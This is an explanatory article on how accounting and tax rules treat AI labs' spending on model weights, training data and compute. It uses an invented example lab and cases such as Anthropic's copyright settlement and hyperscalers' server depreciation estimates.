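# How Accounting and Tax Rules Treat AI Model Weights, Training Data and Compute

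## What an AI lab pays for, and when a cost becomes an asset

An AI lab, meaning a company that trains large AI models, spends heavily on data, computing power and staff. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights, and the lab can sell access to the model that runs on them. Under US accounting rules, most of the spending reduces profit in the year it happens, and the file seldom appears among the company's assets.

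The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes US GAAP, the accounting rules for US companies, and the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes IFRS, which companies in most other countries use. Tax authorities have their own rules, so one payment can lower a company's reported profit in one year and its taxable income in another. US GAAP has no standard for AI. *How To Account for AI Spend Under U.S. GAAP* (2026), a guide from the accounting firm Crowe, lists five existing standards that accountants have to apply to AI spending, though much of that guidance was written long before generative AI.

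Compute, the use of specialised chips, is the biggest operating expense at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

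### What the money buys

An AI model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called the model weights. To train the model, the lab runs data through it, measures how wrong its predictions are, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this on thousands of chips for weeks or months. The finished weights are a file that anyone with access can copy at almost no cost.

Training data is the text, code, images, recordings, and examples written or graded by people that a model learns from. A lab may pay publishers for licences. It also pays employees or contractors to collect, clean and label data, and pays for chips when it uses one model to generate data for another.

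An exploratory training run tests an idea, often at small scale, before the lab commits a large budget to it. A final training run produces the version that the lab releases. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that the experiments that prepare a final run are commonly called "derisking runs", and it excludes them when it estimates what a final run costs. The distinction matters because most of the research money goes on exploration. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at about $5 billion, of which 9.6% went to final runs. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese labs. The rest went to experiments, generated data and models that the labs never released.

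These shares are estimates with wide error bars. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their total research compute when they went public, but neither gave a figure for final runs. Denain and Wu estimated that figure from the amount of calculation each released model needed, an assumed chip efficiency and an assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Leaving MiniMax's Hailuo models out of the final-run total lowers the company's share to about 12%, which they treat as a lower bound. No plausible change in the assumptions would make final runs the majority of either company's research compute.

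Staff are the other large cost. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts researchers' pay, including company shares, at 29–49% of the cost of developing the models it examined, computing hardware at 47–64%, and energy at 2–6%. Without the shares, researchers' pay falls to 19–33%.

Inference means running a finished model to answer customers' requests. Its cost rises with use, whereas the cost of a training run stays the same however many customers the model attracts. Labs report most spending on building models as research and development expense, and the compute that serves customers as cost of revenue. For 2024, OpenAI's audited figures were $7.81 billion of research and development and $2.65 billion of cost of revenue, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Inference's share of spending varies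 between labs. Epoch AI estimates that it was about 28% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025 and about 3% of Z.ai's in the first half of that year, though the Anthropic figure is based on press reports of the company's own projections.

The cost of a model's weights is the share of the lab's spending on data, chips and people that an accountant assigns to them, because no one bills the lab for the weights themselves. Much of the difficulty in accounting for models comes from this allocation.

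### Expense now, or asset first

A company's income statement subtracts costs from revenue to show profit over a period, usually a quarter or a year. Its balance sheet lists its assets, debts and other liabilities as of a single date. Nearly every payment a lab makes eventually appears on the income statement as a cost, but some are first recorded as assets on the balance sheet.

Expensing a cost means charging it against profit in the period when the company incurs it. Capitalising a cost means recording it as an asset and charging it against profit over later years. The yearly charge is called amortisation for intangible assets, such as a software licence, and depreciation for physical ones, such as a server. Its size depends on the asset's useful life, the period over which the company expects the asset to contribute to its cash flows.

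Suppose a company pays $300,000 for software that it expects to use for three years, and earns $250,000 a year before that cost. If it expenses the payment, it reports a loss of $50,000 in Year 1 and a profit of $250,000 in each of Years 2 and 3. If it capitalises the payment and amortises it evenly, it reports a profit of $150,000 every year. Either way, total profit over the three years is $450,000, and the company pays the cash on the same day.

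Capitalising relies on estimates, however. If the managers had estimated a useful life of five years, the yearly charge would have been $60,000 and the Year 1 profit $190,000, with no change in the business. Estimates can also be wrong. Suppose that at the start of Year 2 a better product makes the software nearly useless, and the company expects to recover only $80,000 of the $200,000 still on its balance sheet. It has to record an impairment, a write-down of an asset whose recorded amount the company no longer expects to recover. The company deducts $120,000 from profit at once and the remaining $80,000 over the two years left.

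| Charge against profit ($ thousand) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensed at once | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Capitalised, three-year life | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Capitalised, then impaired at the start of Year 2 | 100 | 160 | 40 | 300 |

A company may capitalise a cost only if the cost gives it an asset. The FASB defines an asset as "a present right of an entity to an economic benefit". The IASB's definition is similar: a present economic resource that the company controls as a result of a past event. A server gives the company such a right, but the electricity it used last month does not. According to FASB's *Concepts Statement 8 Chapter 5 Recognition and Derecognition*, information about the item also has to be relevant to the people who read the accounts, and the benefits of recording it should justify the costs.

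Whether a lab may record model weights as an asset depends mostly on the accounting tests for software, because accountants generally class these models as software. Deloitte's *Tech spotlight*, for instance, calls generative AI "essentially a form of software." These tests are narrower than the ordinary idea of an asset, which the weights appear to fit because the lab controls the file and earns money from it.

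### Cost and value

A balance sheet mostly lists what a company paid for its assets, less the amortisation or depreciation so far, rather than what they are worth. Exceptions include shares that trade on a stock exchange, where anyone can look up the price.

This is because an auditor can check a payment of $90 million against an invoice and a bank statement, while the value of a set of weights depends on how long customers will prefer the model, what they will pay, and when a competitor will release a better one. The lab's own managers are best placed to forecast these things, but they gain from a high valuation.

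Under the international framework, as published by the Australian standard setter, the AASB, financial reports are meant to give investors, lenders and other creditors information that helps them decide whether to provide money to a company. Under both the US and international frameworks, the reports are not meant to show what the company is worth. Investors have to estimate that themselves, using the accounts as one input.

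The gap between an AI lab's recorded assets and what investors will pay for it can be very wide. OpenAI ended 2025 with just over $50 billion of recorded assets, about half of it cash, according to *OpenAI, adding it up* by capefearadvisors, which cites the audited balance sheet. In March 2026 the company closed a $122 billion funding round, so investors paid more than twice its recorded year-end assets for only part of the company. Some of what they paid for was surely the models and the staff's ability to build the next ones, and little of that was on the balance sheet.

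### The 1974 rule on research costs

Before 1974, some US companies capitalised research spending and others expensed it, so two firms with identical laboratories could report different profits. A reasonable argument for capitalising was based on matching, the aim of charging a cost in the same period as the revenue it helps to earn. Research done this year earns its revenue later, if it earns any.

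In October 1974 the FASB issued Statement No. 2, which required companies to expense all research and development costs when they incur them, rather than record them as assets, starting with financial years that began in 1975. The Board's two main reasons were that the benefits of a research project are highly uncertain when the money is spent, and that spending more doesn't reliably produce better results.

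O'Reilly's textbook *Research and Development Costs* shows why matching costs to revenue breaks down in practice. Some spending goes on basic research with no product in view, some on failures, and some brings benefits that nobody foresaw. AI labs have the same problem. A training run that fails in March may teach researchers how to set up one that succeeds in September, and there is no reliable way to tell how much of the March cost belongs to the September model. Core2Learn's *Accounting for Research and Development*, another textbook, adds that the estimated probability of success is open to manipulation for years, and that often the only certain figure is the amount spent. If managers could capitalise the projects they expected to succeed, they could raise this year's profit by overstating the chances of more projects.

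The new rule had less effect than one might expect, at least on big companies. Nix examined the financial reports of 182 companies and found 21 that disclosed switching from capitalising to expensing because of it. Most of the others had presumably been expensing already.

The Statement covers wages, materials, outside services and a share of overheads. It defines research as a planned search for new knowledge that may be useful in a new product, and development as turning that knowledge into a plan or design. Both get the same treatment. Companies must disclose the total they expensed in each period, which is the origin of the research and development figure in every US lab's accounts. The rule makes an exception for some purchased items if they have an alternative future use, meaning a use beyond the current research project that needs no further development of the item. Assets acquired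 by taking over another business and certain software costs are also exempt from immediate expensing. KPMG's *Research and development* (2025) describes the guidance as largely unchanged since 1974.

Under Crowe's guide, the cost of an exploratory run is a research cost when the lab incurs it, and it remains one even if the model becomes a great success. The lab cannot later move the cost onto its balance sheet because the product sold well.

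### The example lab

The rules are easier to follow with fixed numbers. The example lab is an invented company that builds one model in Year 1 and sells access to it in Years 2 and 3. In Year 1 it spends $1,000 million:

| Year 1 payment | $ million |
|---|---|
| Compute for exploratory runs | 300 |
| Compute for the final training run | 400 |
| Three-year data licence | 90 |
| Researchers' pay | 160 |
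| Safety testing before release | 50 |
| **Total** | **1,000** |

The lab pays its researchers $40 million for work on the final run and $120 million for everything else. It reuses the licensed data for later models. In each of Years 2 and 3, the model earns $1,000 million and costs $400 million to run for customers.

The example lab spends a larger share of its training compute budget on the final run than real labs do. It spends $400 million of $700 million, or 57%, while Denain and Wu estimate shares between about 10% and 23% for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. A real lab with the same compute bill would have spent perhaps $70–160 million on the final run and the rest on working out how to do it.

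## Recording the cost of training data

Of the example lab's five payments in Year 1, the $90 million data licence is the most likely to appear on its balance sheet as an asset. If the lab had spent the same $90 million gathering the data itself, it would have had to charge the whole sum against profit immediately. The treatment differs because the licence gives the lab rights under a contract.

US GAAP has no specific guidance on data. In Issue 00-20, the FASB's Emerging Issues Task Force, which settles narrow accounting questions, discussed how a company should account for the cost of filling a database that it sells access to. The task force reached no consensus, and the FASB has not addressed the topic since, according to KPMG's *Software data costs* (2026). Crowe reports that when the Board revised its rules in 2025 for software that companies build for their own use, it left training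 data alone because it considered the question outside the project's scope. China's finance ministry, by contrast, has written rules on data as an asset.

Accountants therefore apply the general rules for intangible assets, research and software. KPMG has set out how it interprets these rules for training data, but other accounting firms treat some cases differently.

### Data that a lab collects or makes itself

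KPMG distinguishes data that a company licenses from data that it generates internally. Companies generally expense the cost of internally generated data as they incur it.

Data that a lab scrapes from public websites with automated software counts as internally generated because the lab doesn't buy or license it from a supplier. The lab's costs are engineers' time, network traffic, storage and the computing needed to filter out low-quality data, and it records most of these as expenses immediately. If it buys servers to hold the data, it depreciates them like other physical equipment.

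AI labs collect conversations, corrections and ratings of answers from users as a by-product of their service. A lab usually pays users nothing for this data, so it records only the costs of storing and sorting it. Part of what users get in return may be a free version of the product, but nobody sets a price on that exchange, and the accounts do not show it as a cost of data.

Labelling is harder to classify because the lab often pays an outsider to do it. Contractors write model answers, grade outputs or mark up images. In Crowe's view, a lab should expense the cost of collecting, labelling and cleaning data for a research programme, whether its own employees or an outside firm does the work. The exception for items with an alternative future use covers only assets acquired from others, and a contractor who labels the lab's own data is selling a service. If the same contractor instead sold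 the lab a finished set of graded examples, the lab would have acquired an asset and the exception might apply, even though the resulting files could be nearly identical.

Kruger (2026), writing for the accounting firm EisnerAmper in *Accounting for AI Data and Consumption Cost*, takes the same view of cleaning and would expense the manual work of removing duplicates and poor-quality text, masking personal details and adding synthetic (model-generated) data. However, the software that a lab writes to do this work can be an asset if it functions independently, serves several models and passes the usual accounting tests for software.

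A lab that generates its own synthetic data pays mainly for chips, and the cost can be large. This spending is part of the research compute that Denain and Wu count separately from final training runs, and none of it would give the lab a data asset.

A lab's balance sheet is a poor guide to the data it holds. If two labs held equally useful datasets, one licensed from publishers and the other written by contractors and models, only the lab with the licences would record an asset.

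### Licensed data: one use or several

A company that licenses data normally records the licence as an intangible asset at cost, including transaction costs such as legal fees, and amortises it over the data's useful life. If the data is used to train AI, however, software accounting rules can change this treatment, and which rules apply depends on how customers will get the model.

Internal-use software is software that a company runs itself. Under US GAAP, it also includes software that customers can use only as a hosted service, such as many well-known chatbots. External-use software is software that a company sells or licenses for customers to run. Under either set of rules, the first question is whether the data has a use beyond the model the lab bought it for, but the tests differ.

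For external-use software, the test is alternative future use, as in the 1974 research rules. The company must reasonably expect to benefit from another use of the data in the condition it was in when bought. For internal-use software, KPMG asks only whether the data has "other uses", meaning the company can use it for more than one purpose. Plans for several applications are enough, even if some are at an early stage and may fail. An existing model that needs the data for maintenance also counts as another use.

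Suppose a lab licenses raw speech recordings to train one model and plans to use them for a second model after paying for transcripts. Under the research rules, the second use would not count as an alternative future use, because it depends on developing the recordings further. If the lab offers both models only as hosted services, the second use could well count as another use under the internal-use software test. That test is looser because US GAAP does not define the development of internal-use software as a research and development activity.

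Crowe applies the stricter test to any data bought for an AI research programme. It lists signs that data would pass: a licence that permits use across several products, a documented plan to reuse the data, general-purpose content, and a term of several years. Signs that it would fail include a licence restricted to one model and data with no practical value beyond one task. Crowe also warns that a company has to settle the data's purpose when it buys it. If the company buys data during a research project and later describes it as a production purchase, without documents from the time of purchase, it risks a material misstatement, which is an error large enough to mislead investors.

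If the data has several uses, the lab records it as an asset under both tests. A company building software to sell can then add part of the yearly amortisation to the recorded cost of the product, once it has shown that it can build the product to its design. A company building a hosted model cannot, because the internal-use rules allow only direct costs to be capitalised, and a share of a dataset that serves several projects is an indirect cost.

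### Licensed data: before, during and after development

The accounting treatment of data used only for one hosted model depends on when the lab pays for it. The lab expenses data costs until capitalisation begins, which is roughly when managers have committed the money and completion is probable. It then adds data costs to the model's recorded cost until the model is substantially complete. After that, it expenses them again unless the new data gives the model new abilities.

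KPMG defines a new ability as an additional task the software can perform. Retraining a model on this year's news so it can keep answering questions about current events is maintenance, and the lab expenses the data. Retraining a text model so it can also interpret X-rays would be an upgrade. Many cases fall in between, since a general-purpose model has no fixed list of tasks. KPMG recommends involving the software developers in the decision. The test also depends on the type of software. For software sold to customers, an update qualifies as an enhancement if it extends the product's life or makes it significantly easier to sell. For hosted software, a longer life or greater efficiency is not enough. A lab could therefore retrain two similar models on the same data and capitalise the cost for the one it sells while expensing it for the one it hosts.

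Crowe would record data bought for direct use in a released or committed system as a separate intangible asset, whereas KPMG would add the cost of training data to the cost of the model or, after release, expense it as maintenance.

The firms also disagree about data that a model searches when answering but is not trained on, such as a news archive. KPMG would apply the general rules for intangible assets, under which a company records licensed data as an asset. Kruger would expense such data if only one model uses it, because the data then has a single use. No standard settles the question, so two labs with identical contracts could report different profits.

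### The example lab's licence

The example lab pays for its licence at the start of Year 1 and sells its model only as a hosted service. The data has other uses because the lab will reuse it for later models, so the lab records an asset of $90 million and charges $30 million against profit in each of the three years. The asset stands at $60 million at the end of Year 1 and $30 million at the end of Year 2. Even if the lab records the weights as an asset, their recorded cost includes none of the $90 million, because the yearly charge is an indirect cost of any one model.

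If the lab expenses everything else it spends in Year 1, its loss for that year is $940 million instead of $1,000 million. In Years 2 and 3 its profit is $570 million a year instead of $600 million. Total profit over the three years is $200 million either way.

Now suppose that the licence lets the lab train this one model and no other. The cost leaves the data line of the balance sheet, and the date of purchase decides where it goes:

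| Data cost charged against profit ($ million) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data serves several models | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| One model, bought before capitalisation begins | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| One model, bought after capitalisation begins | 0 | 45 | 45 | 90 |

In the last row, the lab adds the $90 million to the cost of the weights and spreads it over the two years in which the model earns money. A supplier may deliver data in batches over the life of a contract. If half the data arrived before capitalisation began and half after, the lab would charge $45 million in Year 1 and $22.5 million in each later year.

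The three-year life is an estimate. If the lab expected the data to be useful for only two years, it would charge $45 million in each of Years 1 and 2. A lab also arguably gets most of the benefit from data when it trains on it, and KPMG notes that the pattern of amortisation should reflect how the company consumes the benefits. A lab that used the data mostly in Year 1 might therefore have to charge more than a third of the cost that year.

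The accounting also depends on the form of the contract. Kruger treats a right to access data for a limited time as a service, and would expense the fee over the service period whatever stage the project has reached. For the example lab, this gives the same $30 million a year. The unused part of the payment would still be on the balance sheet, but as a prepaid expense.

### Reported data licences

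Most data licence prices are private, and the best figures tend to come from sellers or the press. Reddit disclosed in its 2024 prospectus that it had signed data licences worth $203 million, with terms of two to three years, and expected at least $66.4 million in revenue from them that year. Press reports put Google's payments at about $60 million a year. Reddit spreads the income over the contract terms and reports it under "other revenue", separately from advertising. Google's contract gives it a continuing feed of Reddit posts, which looks more like Kruger's access service than a one-off purchase of a dataset.

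OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, the publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*, is harder to classify. The *Journal* reported that it could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in cash and partly in credits for using OpenAI's technology. The agreement lets OpenAI show News Corp's journalism in answers to users and use it to improve its products. OpenAI's accountants would have to decide how much of the price relates to training and how much to display, since the rules for the two can differ. They would also have to value the credits, which OpenAI provides by running its models for the publisher. The companies did not announce the price or the accounting treatment.

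### Anthropic's settlement with authors

The largest known payment connected with training data settled a lawsuit and bought no data. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the company for downloading pirated copies of their books from the online libraries Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), filed on 5 September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion plus interest, or about $3,000 a book.

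The settlement's terms explain why the payment is a legal loss. According to Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), authors in the settlement gave up only claims about Anthropic's acquisition and copying of their works up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over its future conduct and over what its models produce. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them. It has told the court that it trained none of its commercially released models on either dataset. Anthropic therefore gained no right to use the books and cannot keep the files, so it has no asset to record.

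One could argue that the settlement is a late payment for data, since the claims covered the use of the books in training and internal research. The company would then expense it as research and development, because a payment for past research use, with no right to future use, has no alternative future use. Profit would be the same, but the expense would appear on a different line of the income statement. If a settlement also granted a licence for future training, the company would have to divide the price between the legal loss and the licence, and could record the licence as an asset.

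US GAAP requires a company to record a loss from a lawsuit once the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. Anthropic signed its copyright settlement in September 2025, so the charge belongs in that year's accounts, although the payments run into 2027. The amount was also nearly fixed from the start. Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025) describes terms under which Anthropic would have owed another $3,000 for each book above 500,000. The final list had 482,460 books. Anthropic does not get unclaimed money back.

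The $1.5 billion settlement is large beside Anthropic's other costs. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026), which relays Reuters' reporting on the draft prospectus, puts Anthropic's 2025 operating expenses at $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. If Anthropic included the whole settlement in those expenses, it accounted for about 12% of them, and more than a quarter of everything other than compute and infrastructure. An investor would want to separate the settlement from the cost of building models, because a one-off legal loss is a poor guide to what the next model will cost.

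The court gave final approval to the settlement on 20 July 2026. AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* (2026) lists four instalments: two of $300 million, then two of $450 million due in September 2026 and September 2027. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) cites a report by the authors' lawyers that Anthropic made the first $450 million payment on 19 August 2026, about five weeks early. If it also paid the two earlier instalments on time, it has paid $1,050 million and still owes $450 million. The remaining debt is a liability on its balance sheet, and paying it will reduce cash without reducing profit again.

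Three appeals had been filed by early September 2026, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Two came from law firms and concern lawyers' fees, which come out of the settlement fund and do not change what Anthropic pays. The third came from an author who objects to the size of the payouts and to the exclusion of books without registered copyrights. It could delay payments to authors, but Anthropic's loss would probably change only if a court overturned the settlement's approval.

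### Orders to delete data or models

Destroying the pirated books probably had little effect on Anthropic's accounts, since a company would not normally have recorded pirated files as an asset. The Authors Guild says Anthropic must destroy the original files and any copies that came from them, but does not mention deleting models.

Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models as well as data, because deleting a dataset does not remove what a model has already learned from it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with those pictures, as well as data it had improperly kept. In 2022 the FTC obtained a similar order against WW International, formerly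 Weight Watchers, over data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. Neither case involved a large language model, so it is untested how such an order would work for a model that cost billions.

The effect of a deletion order on a lab's accounts would depend on how the lab had recorded the cost of the data. Suppose that at the start of Year 2 a court finds that the example lab's supplier had no right to license the data, and orders the lab to delete it. The data asset is recorded at $60 million and can no longer earn anything, so the lab writes off the full $60 million in Year 2, instead of charging $30 million in each of Years 2 and 3. The model still earns $1,000 million a year. The lab might recover some money from the supplier, but it would account for that separately.

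If the lab had bought the data under the one-model licence after capitalisation began, the same order might cause no write-off, because the $90 million would be part of the recorded cost of the weights and the weights would still earn enough to recover it. If the order also covered the model, the lab would write off the entire $90 million, along with any compute and pay it had capitalised into the weights.

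A lab that had expensed everything would have nothing to write off in either case. Losing the model would not immediately change its balance sheet, but the lab would later have less revenue and have to pay to train a replacement. In this example, it would lose $1,000 million of revenue a year, less the $400 million it costs to serve customers.

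## Recording the cost of compute

Compute is the example lab's largest cost in Year 1, at $700 million of the $1,000 million total. The figures so far are based on renting it from a cloud provider. If the lab bought or leased servers for the same training job, it would end up with the same weights but very different accounts.

The accounting rules for compute depend on the type of contract. A company generally applies the property and equipment rules to hardware it buys, the lease rules to hardware it leases, and the cloud-service rules to hardware it uses as a service, according to EisnerAmper's *US GAAP Considerations for AI Infrastructure* (2026).

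### Renting, leasing and buying

The differences show up partly in the cash-flow statement, which divides the cash that came in and went out over a period into operating activities (running the business), investing activities (mainly buying long-lived assets) and financing activities (raising and repaying money).

A lab that rents cloud capacity expenses the fee as it uses the chips and reports the payment under operating activities in its cash flow statement. For this capacity, its balance sheet shows only fees it has paid in advance or still owes. If the cost of serving customers is also entirely cloud rent, the example lab expenses $700 million in Year 1 and $400 million in each of Years 2 and 3.

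Now suppose the lab instead buys $1,400 million of servers, enough to do all of this work. On the day of purchase, its cash falls by $1,400 million, its property and equipment rises by the same amount, and its profit does not change. The cash-flow statement shows the payment as capital expenditure under investing activities. Under the 1974 research rule, the lab doesn't have to expense the servers at once, because they have an alternative future use, such as training the next model or answering customers' requests. The lab then charges depreciation each year. Because depreciation uses no cash, the cash-flow statement adds it back to profit to calculate operating cash flow.

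Leases are harder to recognise, since a contract for cloud capacity can contain one without using the word. Accounting Today's *AI is changing infrastructure economics and accounting models* lists the signs of a lease: the contract specifies particular servers, and the customer directs their use and has the right to substantially all of their economic benefits. A contract for 10,000 chips in whichever building the provider chooses is probably for a service, while a contract for a hall of servers that the provider cannot swap or lend to anyone else probably contains a lease.

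A company with a lease records a right-of-use asset and a liability, both based on what the future payments are worth today. If the example lab pays $500 million at the end of each of three years, and its borrowing rate is 10%, both start at $1,243 million. In an operating lease, the lab charges an even $500 million a year and reports the payments under operating activities. In a finance lease, which is closer to buying on credit, the lab would charge amortisation on the asset plus interest on the debt, about $539 million in Year 1, $501 million in Year 2 and $460 million in Year 3. It would report repayments of the debt under financing activities. Companies may leave leases of a year or less off the balance sheet.

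| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Asset left after Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Charge against profit** | | | | |
| Cloud service | 700 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Operating lease | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Owned, three-year life | 467 | 467 | 467 | 0 |
| Owned, six-year life | 233 | 233 | 233 | 700 |
| **Cash paid** | | | | |
| Cloud service | 700 | 400 | 400 | |
| Operating lease | 500 | 500 | 500 | |
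| Owned | 1,400 | 0 | 0 | |

The figures for owned and leased servers leave out electricity, buildings and technicians, which a cloud provider includes in its price. With every other cost treated as before, the lab's Year 1 loss is $940 million if it rents, $707 million if it owns servers and depreciates them over three years, and $473 million if it depreciates them over six. Its annual profit in Years 2 and 3 is $570 million, $503 million and $737 million, respectively.

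The gap is wider still in EBITDA, or profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. In Year 2 the lab's EBITDA is $600 million if it rents and $1,000 million if it owns, because EBITDA leaves out depreciation but not cloud fees.

Amazon is a large example of a company that owns its compute. Amazon (2026) reported an operating margin of 13.9% for the third quarter of 2026, its highest ever. But its free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, was minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). The company expects to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, and most of the 2026 spending will reduce profit only in later years.

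Reported capital spending depends partly on accounting choices. In July 2026 Microsoft cut its capital spending forecast for the calendar year from about $190 billion to $175 billion without changing its investment plans, according to CFO Dive. The forecast fell because Microsoft had lengthened the assumed life of its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years. A lease usually counts as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's life, and accountants often use 75% as the threshold. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year building's life but only 60% of a 25-year building's, so more of Microsoft's future leases will be operating leases, which it leaves out of capital spending.

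Leases that have not started yet do not appear on the balance sheet. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in Meta's accounts for March 2026, lists $182.88 billion of such leases, mostly for data centres, and another $237.67 billion of contracts that Meta cannot cancel, mostly for cloud capacity, servers and data centres. The labs have made similar commitments.

### Servers that do several jobs

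A company that owns its computing hardware has to divide the depreciation between research and serving customers. Amazon's *Segment Information* describes one method, which is to allocate the cost of technology infrastructure among divisions by usage. Most of Amazon's cost goes to its cloud business. Alphabet, Google's parent, includes depreciation of its technical infrastructure in cost of revenue, according to its *FAQs and General Information*.

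A lab could split the cost of its servers between research and serving customers according to the chip-hours each uses. In Year 1 the example lab's servers only do research, so it reports all $233 million of depreciation (on the six-year life) as research and development. If the servers spend three-quarters of Year 2 serving customers, $175 million goes to cost of revenue and $58 million to research. The lab's gross margin, the share of revenue left after cost of revenue, is then 82.5%. If managers counted only half the hours as serving customers, perhaps because they treated idle time as research, the gross margin would be 88%. Total profit would be the same, but the model would look more profitable to investors who judge it by gross margin.

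Sharing compute also affects whether any of it can be included in the recorded cost of a model. The internal-use software rule excludes indirect costs, which is why the example lab could not add its data licence to the cost of the weights, and the same rule applies to compute. KPMG treats the depreciation of servers that are not dedicated to the software as an indirect cost, and does the same for cloud fees. The final run uses $400 million of the example lab's $700 million of training compute, so about $133 million of the Year 1 depreciation relates to it. If the same servers also run experiments and later serve customers, the lab cannot add that $133 million to the cost of the weights, however precisely it measures the amount.

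If the lab instead signed a $400 million cloud contract for a cluster used only for the final run, the fee would be a direct cost. The lab could capitalise it if the project also met the other tests for software. Two labs could therefore buy the same amount of computing for the same run, but only the one with the dedicated contract could record the cost as part of a model.

The rules are looser for external-use software. As with data, KPMG says companies can include a share of hardware and cloud costs in the product's recorded cost once they have proved the design, even though these costs are indirect. EisnerAmper says companies rarely do this, because the compute is not usually dedicated to one project. KPMG does not list dedicated compute as a condition, so timing may be a better explanation. Some companies cannot show that the product works until very late in development, when little of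 the cost remains.

### How long a server lasts

Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, collected the useful lives that the largest buyers of servers assume in their latest annual reports:

| Company | Assumed life of servers | Change since January 2025 | Stated effect on 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, five for some | Some cut from six years to five | Depreciation up $1.4 billion, net income down $1.0 billion |
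| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Most raised to 5.5 years | Depreciation down $2.92 billion, net income up $2.59 billion |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None | – |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None | – |

None of these companies reports a separate useful life for AI chips. Microsoft reports a wide range, and its AI servers could be at either end.

On 1 January 2025, Amazon shortened its estimates of the useful life of servers, while Meta lengthened its own. Amazon made the change because technology was developing faster, particularly in AI, according to its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*. Meta's change added $1.00 to its earnings per share, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

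Earlier changes had mostly raised profit. Alphabet extended the useful life of its servers from four years to six in 2023, which cut that year's depreciation by $3.9 billion and raised net income by $3.0 billion, as *The Useful Life Question* reports. Microsoft made the same change in its 2023 financial year. Amazon went from five years to six in 2024, which raised that year's net income by $2.5 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. It partly reversed the change a year later.

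When a company changes its estimate of an asset's useful life, it spreads the remaining cost over the new remaining life and does not restate past profits. Suppose the example lab assumes six years, then decides at the start of Year 3 that it will scrap the servers at the end of that year. By then it has charged $467 million, so the other $933 million falls in Year 3. Profit that year is $37 million instead of $737 million, and the accounts for Years 1 and 2 still show the low charges.

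### The argument over long lives

Michael Burry, the investor portrayed in *The Big Short*, called stretching the useful lives of servers "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026), he reasons that Nvidia releases new chips every 12 to 18 months, which shortens the economic life of the old ones.

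The effect he describes is greatest while spending is growing, as it still is at the large cloud companies. If the example lab bought $1,400 million of servers every year, its annual depreciation would reach $1,400 million in Year 3 on a three-year life and in Year 6 on a six-year life. The longer life would give higher profits until Year 6, when depreciation would become the same on both.

Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, defends the companies' estimates but not the accounting rules. Useful life depends on a company's own plans, so two companies can reasonably assume different lives for the same chip. A company that replaces servers early should also subtract their expected sale price from the cost it depreciates. If the example lab planned to sell its servers for $500 million after three years, it would charge $300 million a year, which is much closer to the $233 million for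 a six-year life than to the $467 million for a three-year life with no resale value. Cooper adds that mistaken estimates eventually show up in profit, citing charges of about $920 million that Amazon took on equipment it retired early.

His own complaint is that US GAAP doesn't require companies to depreciate the parts of an asset separately, as IFRS does when a part makes up a significant share of the asset's cost. Suppose the lab's $1,400 million consisted of $1,000 million of chips that last four years and $400 million of racks and power equipment that last ten. Depreciation would be $290 million a year for the first four years if the two were depreciated separately, compared with $233 million a year if everything were depreciated over six years.

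So far, the rental market has favoured the companies. Duprey reports that Carmen Li, head of the rental-price tracker Silicon Data, sees rents rising for some older chips. Nvidia's finance chief said in August 2026 that its compute was "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". Nvidia has an interest in saying so because it sells the chips, but Silicon Data's prices also suggest strong demand.

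However, this evidence comes from a period of shortage, which Nvidia expects to last at least until the end of its 2028 financial year. Newer chips could ease the shortage and reduce demand for older ones. Nvidia began shipping its Hopper chips in 2022, so the oldest are about four years old, and the last two years of a six-year life are still a forecast.

Critics sometimes apply a stricter test of how long a chip lasts. Fortune (2026) quotes Brightman, who argues that the real lives of AI hardware are much shorter than five or six years. The article defines a chip as economically obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running costs and the cost of the capital tied up in it. But a company that has already paid for a chip will keep using it as long as it earns more than it costs to run. Brightman's argument is therefore more about whether the chips were a good investment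 than about how long companies will use them.

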